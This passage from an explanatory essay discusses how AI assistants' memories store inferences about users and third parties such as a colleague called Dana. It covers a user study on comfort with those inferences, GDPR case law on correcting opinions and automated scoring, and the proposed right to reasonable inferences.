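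Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77 percent of the inferences accurate. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Many of these participants objected less to the inference itself than to not understanding how the software could have made it.

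Some discomfort came from overgeneralization. The software described one participant's single request as an ongoing habit, and the participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Other inferences were accurate but unwelcome, including one related to gender identity.

Participants' comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Participants wanted to correct or withdraw false inferences, restrict the use of accurate but private ones, and let temporary ones expire. Current products are better at correcting and deleting inferences than at restricting their use. Separate project memories in ChatGPT and Claude come closest to restricting use, since they can keep a note within one project.

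The participants were few, fairly young and familiar with AI, and they judged the researchers' software rather than ChatGPT's own memory. They judged only inferences about themselves. They were least willing to share inferences about relationships, but the researchers didn't ask the other people in those relationships for their views.

### Dana has no settings page

All the controls in the first table belong to the account holder. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user asks for an update to their manager, and Claude already knows who the manager is and "how she likes updates written". The user can edit that belief, but the manager can't, even though she knows her own preferences best.

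Dana's employer may have trouble finding the note too. On Claude's business plans, an organization's administrators can't view or edit a member's individual memories, though Anthropic includes memory entries in data exports. If the administrators switch memory off, existing entries remain, but members can no longer see or delete them in their settings. To show Dana the note, the employer would have to search an export or ask the manager to look for it.

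Letting Dana read the manager's memory file could expose the manager's private worries or confidential plans about other staff. The assistant could instead suggest that the manager ask Dana what happened before it stores a judgement. That would supply the missing explanation without opening the file, but only if the manager is willing to ask.

### What European law gives Dana

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not that person has an account. Its definition of profiling includes predictions about someone's "performance at work" and "reliability". An agent's note about whether Dana is reliable fits this definition closely.

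Dana's rights apply against the organization that decides why and how to use the data, which in an office is normally the employer. Dana can ask for a copy of the data and should usually get an answer within a month. Dana can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate data, add to incomplete data and, in some circumstances, erase it. If the employer relies on its own legitimate interests to justify using the data, Dana can object, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

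A friend who uses an assistant to keep notes about Dana for purely personal purposes is exempt, but the company that provides the assistant may still have duties. According to its privacy notice, Google relies on legitimate interests to process information that Gemini users supply about other people, such as an email from a contact. People can also object to Google's use of their personal data or ask it to correct Gemini's answers. Before making either request, Dana would have to suspect that someone's Gemini account contained something that needed correcting.

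#### Can anyone correct an opinion?

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, so Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. The comments were also the examiner's personal data. Similarly, a manager's complaint about Dana would be personal data of both Dana and the manager.

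But Nowak couldn't use the right of correction to change his wrong answers. An exam records what a candidate knew at the time, and wrong answers record that accurately. He could ask for a correction if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments didn't properly record the examiner's judgement. By the same reasoning, Dana could correct a wrong date in the log. It is harder to say what would count as an error in "74 percent likely to be unreliable". That figure came from treating three late reports as independent events, and it may be an accurate record of a bad estimate.

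European regulators gave a similar example in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. A doctor's computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease, and the patient never develops it. The prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, because it only gave a likelihood. The regulators noted that the patient could still add a supplementary statement to the record. For Dana, this may be the most useful right, because the statement could explain that one illness caused all three delays. It would help only if the assistant read it with the note and recalculated.

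An earlier ruling, *YS and Others* (2014), limits what Dana can demand to see. People who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked for the legal analysis in their files. The court held that they were entitled to the personal data in the analysis but that the analysis itself wasn't personal data. Dana might therefore get the note and the list of reports without the reasoning that connects them.

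#### When a score becomes a decision

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An extra reminder wouldn't have such an effect. Losing all urgent work might, if it affected Dana's pay or chances of promotion, but the employer could reply that the decision isn't fully automated because the manager has the final say.

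The court made that reply harder to defend in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A manager who always follows the assistant's recommendation seems to be in a similar position to the bank, though the case concerned credit and not work.

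In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Dana could learn from such an explanation that counting the March delays as one event would lower the estimate from 74 to 24 percent, and would then know which fact to supply.

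#### What has changed

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. Organizations there can now make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds. They must tell the person, let them contest the decision and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

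The EU's AI Act classifies systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits as high-risk, and Dana's assistant could be one of them. The main duties for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data-protection law gives people too little power over the conclusions that others draw about them. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are difficult to verify, and feed into important decisions. An organization would have to explain in advance:

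1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. If the employer used "Dana is unreliable" to assign client work, the inference would do badly on all three points. The data come from one bad month, the label covers far more than reports, and nobody has tested how well the assistant predicts lateness.

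The GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, and Nowak's case confirmed that it covers assessments, so one objection is that existing law is sufficient. But a right to see and annotate an assessment doesn't require anyone to show that the assessment was sound. Wachter and Mittelstadt want to close this gap.

A second objection is that somebody has to decide how reliable a method must be to count as "reasonable", and one that is right 90 percent of the time is still wrong about one person in ten. Companies may also resist revealing their methods, and human managers form poor opinions of people every day without having to justify them.

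In practice, notes in agent memory are harder to justify in advance than a credit score, which a bank designs for a known purpose. An assistant writes thousands of notes in ordinary language, and nobody knows at the time whether a note will later determine who gets a job or only when to send a reminder. Requiring the justification when the assistant first uses a note for an important decision would be more realistic, but by then the note may already have affected many small decisions.

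### How much can people correct?

Rights and settings help only the people who use them. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American Facebook users in 2018, 74 percent hadn't known the site kept a list of their traits and interests. After looking at the list, 27 percent said it described them poorly. People may know more about chatbot memory, which companies advertise, but they don't always choose to turn it on. When Google brought Gemini's memory of past chats to the UK, it turned the feature on by default, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

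The 65 users whose ChatGPT memories Dash and colleagues collected had asked for almost none of them, so they had little reason to go looking. The amount of reading is probably not the main obstacle, since each user had about 32 memories, which take a few minutes to read. If users had to approve each inference as the assistant made it, they wouldn't need to go looking, but they would be interrupted constantly. Monteiro and colleagues leave that trade-off open.

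People can also be wrong about themselves, or prefer a flattering record. Participants rated 77 percent of the inferences accurate, but those ratings measure whether they recognized themselves. In the study by Shang and colleagues, some employees who read their AI-written profiles decided that the model had been right about them. Letting Dana delete the three late reports would make the log less accurate. Dana is the best source on why they were late but not a neutral one, so the assistant should keep the reports and add the explanation to the record, attributed to Dana.

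The way an assistant asks for corrections matters too, because people sometimes adopt the labels others give them. The assistant could show Dana the twelve reports and ask what explains the late ones before showing its own conclusion. Dana would then be answering a question about March instead of responding to the label "unreliable".
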